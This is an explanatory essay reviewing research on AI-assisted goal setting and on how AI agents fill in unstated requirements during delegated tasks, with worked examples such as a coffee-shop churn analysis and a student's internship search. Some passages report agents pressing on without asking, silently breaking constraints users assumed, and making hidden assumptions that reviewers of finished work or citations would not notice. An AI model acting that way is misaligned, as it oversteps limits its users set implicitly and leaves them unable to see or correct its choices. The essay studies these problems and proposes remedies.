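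Even when people choose their own goals, they may feel less inclined to act on them after an AI helps with the wording and planning. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 543 people to name a goal that mattered to them, such as running a marathon or getting a promotion. Some answered two fixed questions, while others worked with chatbots that guided them step by step, suggested examples or commented on their drafts. The chatbot that did all three led to much more specific goals and better plans for when and how to act. But people who used it reported a weaker intention to act, averaging 5.22, than those who answered only the two questions, who averaged 5.87.

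The researchers suggest that spelling out a goal may have shown people how much work it would take, and that the more elaborate chatbot may have left them feeling less in control. If the first explanation is right, the drop could be useful, because a person who gives up on a marathon after seeing the training plan has learned what it would take. The study did not follow people afterwards, so it cannot show whether they went on to do less.

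*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) followed people up after they set goals. The researchers randomly divided 517 employed adults, mostly in Britain and the United States, into three groups and asked them to set three career goals for the coming month. One group just typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their work, what gave them energy and what they most wanted to do. The third group discussed much the same topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and worked out their goals with it.

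| | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 105 | 111 | 107 |
| Progress after two weeks, from 1 to 7 | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Specificity of goals, from 0 to 4 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals that were not about careers | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |

People who used the coach made more progress than people without support (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than people who answered the questionnaire (d = 0.08). Much of the benefit may therefore come from reflecting on good questions, which people can also do with questions printed on paper. However, the questionnaire's advantage over no support was not statistically significant.

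Uneven dropout weakens the comparison with the questionnaire. The software made people spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of them left before finishing, compared with 31 in the other two groups combined. Those who stayed may have been unusually diligent, which would make the questionnaire look better than it was.

The paper's title credits the coach's effect to accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone for one's progress. People did feel more accountable to the coach than to the questionnaire, and a mediation analysis attributed about 0.15 points of progress to this feeling. That is roughly the whole difference between those two groups, which is small enough to be chance. The coach clearly helped compared with no support, but the same analysis found no significant effect through accountability in that comparison. Accountability is a plausible explanation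 of how a coach helps, but the trial does not establish it.

Still, the trial is the best evidence that an AI system can help write goals without making people less likely to pursue them. Commitment did not differ significantly between the groups, although the AI had helped make the goals much more specific. The researchers had instructed Leon to follow people's priorities if people resisted the focus on careers, and many ended up with goals about other parts of their lives. In *Optimized but Unowned*, by contrast, a person whose AI-written goals did not reflect what they wanted had to copy them out anyway.

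### Goals that other people assign

People also work towards goals that employers, teachers and doctors set for them, and psychologists have long disagreed about how much it matters who sets the goal. In the 1980s Gary Latham found that people worked about as hard for an assigned goal as for one they had helped to set, while Miriam Erez found that assigned goals led to much worse performance. They settled the dispute by designing four experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and the three published the results in 1988.

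Much of the disagreement came from how the experimenters talked to people. Latham's experimenters explained the reason for a goal and encouraged people to reach it, while Erez's just told people what to do. People performed about as well when an assigned goal was explained to them as when they helped set it, but they did worse when it was assigned curtly.

The AI-written goals in Chi and colleagues' experiment were closer to the curt kind. The instructions asked GPT-5.2 for three goals and nothing else, so people did not learn why it had picked one part of their reflection over another. Giving reasons might have helped. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. But accepting a moral judgement takes less effort than keeping up an exercise plan, and Latham and Erez's participants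 were doing tasks that the researchers had chosen. Nobody appears to have tested whether an explanation makes people act on a personal goal that an AI wrote.

In a recent trial that did not involve AI, people reduced their phone use more when they chose their own goal than when they were assigned one. *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage* (Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma, 2026) reports the twelve-week trial of 149 people. They were employees and students at an educational institution in India, according to *Monetary Incentives and Goal Selection to Reduce Mobile Screen Usage*, a page about the project from the business school ISB. Some chose a target of cutting their daily phone use by 10%, 20% or 30%. Others were assigned a target of 14%, equal to the average choice, with the same financial incentives. A smaller group had no target.

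People who chose their own target cut their phone use by 26 minutes a day more than people who were assigned one. Their reduction was 73% larger, so the two groups must have cut about 62 and 36 minutes a day, respectively. People who chose their target also met it more often, by 11 percentage points.

These people picked their goals from three numbers that the researchers had drawn up, much as the student might pick from an LLM's list. The trial suggests that people can get much of the benefit of setting a goal by choosing one that someone else wrote.

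The feeling of choice may not be the whole reason. The chosen targets averaged 14%, so at least 60% of the choices must have been the easiest of the three options. Most people who chose therefore had a lower target than those who did not choose, which could explain why they met their targets more often, though not why they cut their phone use by more. Choosing also let people match the target to what they could manage, whereas 14% was too easy for some and too hard for others. An AI system might provide that part of the benefit by proposing well-matched targets, but it would need to know a lot about each person.

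### Advice that people follow

Evidence on AI advice seems at first to contradict the experiment on New Year goals. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice. When the advice was about something with serious consequences, more than 60% still said they had followed it.

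Part of this figure reflects how readily people say yes to such a question. In a comparison group that chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The two studies also counted different things. Luettgau and colleagues counted a person who took up one suggestion from a long conversation as having followed the advice, whereas the 46.6% in Chi and colleagues' headline result excludes people who acted on only one of three AI-written goals. Luettgau and colleagues also had no group that worked out what to do by themselves, so they could not show whether people would have followed their own plans more often.

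The results are compatible because people often act on what an AI tells them, including nearly half of the goals they had to copy out, but act on their own goals more. The conversations also gave people some of the control that the goal experiment had removed, since they chose the problem and could object to suggestions or ignore the ones they disliked. Giving GPT-4o their questionnaire answers and other personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An assistant that can draw on months of a person's conversations could have a larger effect.

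### When AI authorship is likely to weaken pursuit

The risk seems greatest when an AI system gives someone a finished goal without reasons or room for changes, then relies on the person to keep working at it. Only the experiment on New Year goals tested this with an LLM, and it tested all these features together. The career-coach trial suggests that the risk largely disappears when people talk through their priorities first and settle the goals themselves. Chi and colleagues similarly recommend that the person write a draft and the AI suggest revisions, but their experiment did not test this.

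Who wrote an objective probably matters less when a person uses it only once, to compare options. If the student ticks "have a manager with time to teach" on an LLM's list and chooses internship B because of it, she gets that manager even if the objective doesn't feel like hers. Who wrote it matters more for what she has to do afterwards. An LLM that turned the same objective into a weekly plan of questions for her manager would do better to let her choose the questions and how often to ask them.

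None of these studies shows that the goals people pursued harder were better goals. People who talked to GPT-4o about a personal problem were no happier two to three weeks later than people who chatted with it about hobbies, although many said they had followed its advice. *The Power of Autonomy*, a 2025 working paper on the phone trial, reported less depression and anxiety among people who chose their targets, with no comparable improvement in the other groups. But in the published version, Sachdeva and colleagues report that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

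Weak commitment can protect people from a bad goal. If an LLM tells the student to send thirty applications to large firms and she loses interest after four, that would count as a failure in studies like these, but she may have noticed that the plan would not help her find out whether the field suits her.

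## Goals that an AI sets during delegated work

If the student plans to send thirty applications, she can stop once they no longer make sense to her, but an agent with the same plan would probably send all thirty. She may not know that the agent had set itself that target.

### How a short request becomes a set of goals

A short request leaves open many requirements for the result, such as a deadline or a definition. The agent fills them in from the files it can see and what it learned in training. It then splits the task into subgoals and judges each step by the subgoal before it, so an early choice can affect everything that follows.

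Suppose the owner of an online coffee shop asks an agent, "Why are customers leaving?" She has not said what counts as leaving, so the agent defines it as 30 days without a purchase. Of her 1,000 customers, 600 buy a small bag every two weeks and 400 buy a large bag every 60 days, though some in each group stopped buying more than six months ago.

| | Small-bag buyers | Large-bag buyers |
|---|---|---|
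| Customers | 600 | 400 |
| Stopped buying for good | 60 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| No purchase for 30 days | 60 (10%) | 210 (53%) |

On any given day, about half of the 380 active large-bag buyers last ordered more than 30 days ago, so the agent counts about 190 active customers as lost. Its next subgoal is to find out what the lost customers have in common, and it finds that 78% buy large bags. It then tries to win them back by proposing a discount for anyone who has not ordered for 30 days. Some large-bag buyers will use the discount to order a little early, so the number of "lost" customers will fall and the plan will seem to have worked.

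The shop is losing small-bag buyers at twice the rate of large-bag buyers. The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it missed this because of how it defined a lost customer, and that definition changed the question it investigated. If it had counted customers as lost after three times their usual gap between orders, it would have seen the difference. It might then have asked what bothers frequent buyers, found that deliveries were late and proposed a new courier.

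According to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), two AI agents can reach different conclusions about the same task from the same data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data but opposing prior beliefs. The agents analysed the data differently and often reported opposite conclusions.

However, many choices make little difference. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes repeated runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on a question about immigration and social policy that many human analysts had already studied. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many combinations of methods as the human analysts, yet both agents' estimates broadly matched the human consensus.

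### What requests leave out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent responses possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining computer code. They then wrote prompts that stated only some of these requirements and checked how often three LLMs met each requirement, stated or not.

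In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They guessed format requirements well (70.7%) but did poorly on requirements that apply only in some circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. The guesses were also unstable. When the prompt did not ask for skimmable text, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce it between two versions.

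These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so current models probably fill more of the gaps correctly. They still have to learn from each person what that person wants.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied what people leave out when they use deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Over two weeks, three junior researchers reworded 203 questions after seeing an answer, and 176 of the final versions contained information that the first versions lacked. Of those 176, 45% added details about scope, such as the period or place, 37% added precise terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer.

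Wen and colleagues then removed details like these from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. With the vaguer questions, the agents' reports met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well, so someone who checked only the citations would not notice the problem. The agents often continued without asking for the missing details, and relied more on what they had learned in training when they chose search terms.

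Missing limits are especially hard to notice. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which different parts were missing or ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. A person who saw only that the work was finished could not tell that the agent had broken a limit they took for granted.

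### Requests that change midway

People also change their requests as they go. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models keep up with these changes. They took problems with known answers and wrote conversations in which the final request was always the original problem. Before that request, the simulated user revealed a detail, revised one or switched to a related task, each twice. The table shows how often GPT 5.5 gave the right answer.

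| Task | Whole request at once | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% |
| Searching for information | 65% | 57% |
| Fixing software | 86% | 80% |

In mathematics, switching tasks lowered accuracy the most. Two switches alone lowered it to 87.5%, whereas two revisions lowered it only to 97.0%. In database queries, restating the user's current request at every turn raised accuracy after two switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% GPT 5.5 achieved when it had the whole request at once. Reminding a model of the current goal therefore helps, but earlier goals may still interfere.

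In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) found a possible reason inside eight language models. After a user changed a detail, both the old and the new value continued to influence what the model did.

Tack and colleagues' tests used scripted conversations, and real people may change their minds less often or say so more clearly. But the student could have the same problem. If she tells her agent halfway through that she now cares most about learning whether the field suits her, it may keep favouring the large firms it chose when she cared about her résumé. She would do better to restate her whole goal than to mention only the change.

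### How much of the goal-setting the AI does

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a way to measure who sets the goals in a conversation with an AI system. Their tool, CoTrace, describes a goal as an outcome, such as a day's itinerary in New York, plus the requirements that the outcome should meet, such as a rest stop after lunch. It uses LLMs to analyse a conversation in four stages:

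1. It identifies the outcomes and splits each message into actions. An action that proposes a goal or requirement counts as shaping, and one that carries out work counts as executing.
2. It lists the requirements and records which actions created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether each action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. An AI draft that leads a person to ask for something new is an indirect influence.
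4. It adds up these influences for the person and the AI.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker p in role ρ to requirement r is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where the sum covers every action a that the speaker performed in that role, and I(a → r) is the action's influence on the requirement. The researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's output by hand and found it more than 90% accurate.

The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 conversations between people and commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, people did 75% to 89% of the shaping, while the AI did nearly all of the executing. But the AI's share of the shaping was larger for specific requirements than for overall outcomes. As conversations about data analysis went on, the AI began to generate more requirements than the person. The shop owner's case fits this pattern, since she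 chose the question and the agent chose the definition.

Kim and colleagues also compared chatbots with agents, using a second collection of real conversations. The table shows the share of requirements that came from the AI.

| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

The researchers conclude that agents take less initiative over goals than chatbots do. But the two collections had different users and models, and CoTrace tracks goals that are explicit in the record. If the coffee shop's agent wrote the 30-day limit into its code and never mentioned it, CoTrace could easily miss the choice.

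A simulation by Kim and colleagues supports this doubt. LLMs played both the user and the assistant, and in one version the assistant had to send a message before using any tool. The assistant accounted for 42.9% of the requirements in that version and 24.5% when it could use tools without sending one first. The rule may have led the assistant to set more requirements, or only to state more of the ones it set.

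In further simulations, the researchers tried to increase the share of requirements that came from the AI. This share was 30.7% with ordinary requests, 51.5% when the simulated user could steer with open questions such as "could you look into those topics?", and 69.6% when the user could give vague hints. In one case, the user only suggested that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a paper. The assistant then decided, among other things, that the section should be one continuous narrative without subheadings.

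The number of requirements in a session was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the result (−0.002), so an AI system that sets more goals doesn't seem to produce better work, at least by the measures used in these simulations.

### Whether people notice

Kim and colleagues tested whether people notice the AI's contributions. They had ten frequent AI users plan a trip with an LLM, rate who had contributed what, and then look at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Nine said the analysis showed them something they had not been aware of. One agreed with the results but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another decided to write more specific prompts.

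According to the abstract, seeing the analysis changed people's ratings by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. That figure is about who did the work, since people lowered their rating of their own part in it by 1.8 points. Their ratings of how much the AI had shaped the goals changed by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell, leaving the overall average 0.4 points lower. So people revised their views considerably, but they did not generally conclude that the AI had set more of the goals than they had thought. The study is good evidence that some contributions go unnoticed, but it cannot show how many, because it had only ten participants, who may also have been swayed by the scores on the screen.

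People also rarely think of the choices an agent could have made instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people for their beliefs about a question, showed them an AI system's analysis of data on it, and asked again. People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result shifted their beliefs too far towards it. When asked what they would try next, few people named a specific alternative to the AI's choices.

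### Reviewing the plan first

The most common remedy is for the agent to show a plan before it starts. Many programming tools already have a "plan mode", and *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft for spreadsheets. The agent asks about anything unclear and then proposes a plan of up to seven steps, which the person can edit. It changes nothing in the spreadsheet until the person approves.

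Each of the 24 participants did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half created a personal budget and a schedule, and the other half used data to choose a holiday and a film.

| | Plan mode | Immediate start |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements that answered the agent's questions | 37% | 1% |
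| New requirements that followed the agent's edits | 10% | 35% |
| People very satisfied with the spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Planning took 1.6 minutes (about 18%) longer. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan. The finished spreadsheets had similar features with or without plan mode. Most participants still preferred plan mode, and 14 praised being able to edit the plan, although only two edited it directly.

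Kumar and colleagues worry that the agent's questions may determine what a spreadsheet covers. A person who answers questions about income and spending categories may never consider whether the budget should help them work fewer hours. The similarity of the spreadsheets is consistent with this worry, but also with the simpler explanation that people would have asked for the same things anyway.

A plan can also leave out the choice that matters. The researchers told their agent to write one sentence per step and omit low-level details, which keeps a plan readable. Under those instructions, the coffee shop's plan might include the step "identify customers who have left" with no mention of 30 days. The owner would approve it because she wants to identify those customers.

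*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible design for researchers who work with scientific papers. The system puts a plan in the researcher's own document. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, assign each one to themselves or the agent, and correct the results of a step before the next begins, so planning continues during the work.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa on one open question from their own projects and an ordinary chatbot on another, for about 25 minutes each. With Cocoa, they spent slightly longer planning (about 5.4 minutes compared with 4.4), much longer correcting results (3.8 compared with 0.8), and less time just reading them (8.4 compared with 13.5). They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3), but their ratings of usefulness did not differ. They accepted most steps as proposed, editing 28 of 86.

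In the lab, most participants gave the agent even the steps that Cocoa had assigned to them. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and judging what was new about an idea. The group was small and had volunteered to continue, but their choices suggest that short studies may underestimate how much control people want over work that matters to them.

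Both designs work best for choices that an agent can foresee. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that agents make many assumptions at moments that nobody can predict during planning. Cocoa's pauses between steps help if the person checks each result closely enough to see the assumption behind it.

### The objection that people delegate to avoid small decisions

People delegate a task partly to avoid making every decision in it. One participant in Kumar and colleagues' study said of planning with an AI, "I might as well just do that myself". Nine participants who liked to refine their spreadsheets as they worked were less keen on plan mode than the others. People also feel less ownership of goals that an AI wrote, but that matters less when the agent does the work.

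AI developers also expect agents to decide some things on their own. OpenAI explains its rules for its models in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, and it expects agents to fill in details while carefully controlling side effects. People can't avoid leaving such decisions to agents by specifying everything. Yang and colleagues found that models' performance could drop by 19% as a prompt stated more requirements, although newer models may handle long lists better.

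The objection is right about most choices. The coffee shop's owner has no reason to approve the colours of a chart. But the objection assumes that people know which decisions they are handing over. In an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website and approves it, then has to pay a surcharge at the door. The teacher was glad to delegate the search but had never decided to let the agent make assumptions about residency.

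Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish and then showing the person what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In their experiment, people who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme one but reported more mental effort, some of it unhelpful. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit. This approach avoids interruptions, but it comes too late if the agent has already done something hard to undo, such as buying tickets.

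### A test for consequential subgoals

Agents and the people who use them need a way to tell which choices deserve attention. One possible test is whether a different choice would change which outcome the person prefers.

| The agent's choice | A reasonable alternative | Would the preferred outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bars in the shop's chart | Green bars | No |
| Customers leave after 30 days | They leave after three times their usual gap | Yes, from a discount to a new courier |
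| Thirty internship applications | Twenty-five applications | Probably not |
| Large firms only | Firms of any size | Yes, if a small firm would show the student more of the field |

The test has a basis in decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent estimate how much the answer to a question would improve its expected result, and ask only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking. If the same action is best whatever the person answers, the gain is zero.

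Suppose the student's agent estimates a 70% chance that she cares most about her résumé and a 30% chance that she cares most about learning whether the field suits her. It can search only large firms or firms of any size, and it scores the results from 0 to 1.

| | She cares most about her résumé | She cares most about learning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms only | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
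| Firms of any size | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should search large firms, for an expected value of 0.65. If it asks, it can pick the better search in either case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.77. The agent should therefore ask, unless the interruption would be worse for her than losing that extra 0.12.

When the agent should ask depends on how easily she could correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking first is not always efficient when the person can easily correct the result. The coffee shop's agent could finish its analysis without a question, but should check the definition before it sends anyone a discount. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as they reasoned more, so more reasoning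 will not necessarily lead an agent to consider how easily a mistake could be corrected.

The agent also has to notice that it has made a choice, which Wen and colleagues' agents often failed to do. The agent can partly address this by repeating the work with different choices and checking whether the conclusion changes, but the result depends on which alternatives it tries. If the coffee shop's agent tested limits of 20, 30 and 45 days, it would count 68%, 53% and 29% of large-bag buyers as lost, and 10% of small-bag buyers each time. It would conclude that the exact limit hardly matters. Only a much longer limit, or one based on each customer's habits, would reveal the mistake.

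Some choices that pass the test still need the user's permission. If the agent emails the student's lecturers to ask for references, she may prefer the same internship as before but still object that the agent didn't ask her first. Actions that affect other people or are hard to undo therefore need a separate rule, such as OpenAI's requirement to control side effects.

The test is hardest to apply when people form their objectives while deciding. After reading about twenty large firms, the student may start to care about reputation and then say she prefers what the agent found. Her being happy with the result would not show that the choice of large firms was harmless. To find that out, the agent would have to show her some small firms too, before its search had given her a reason to prefer large ones.
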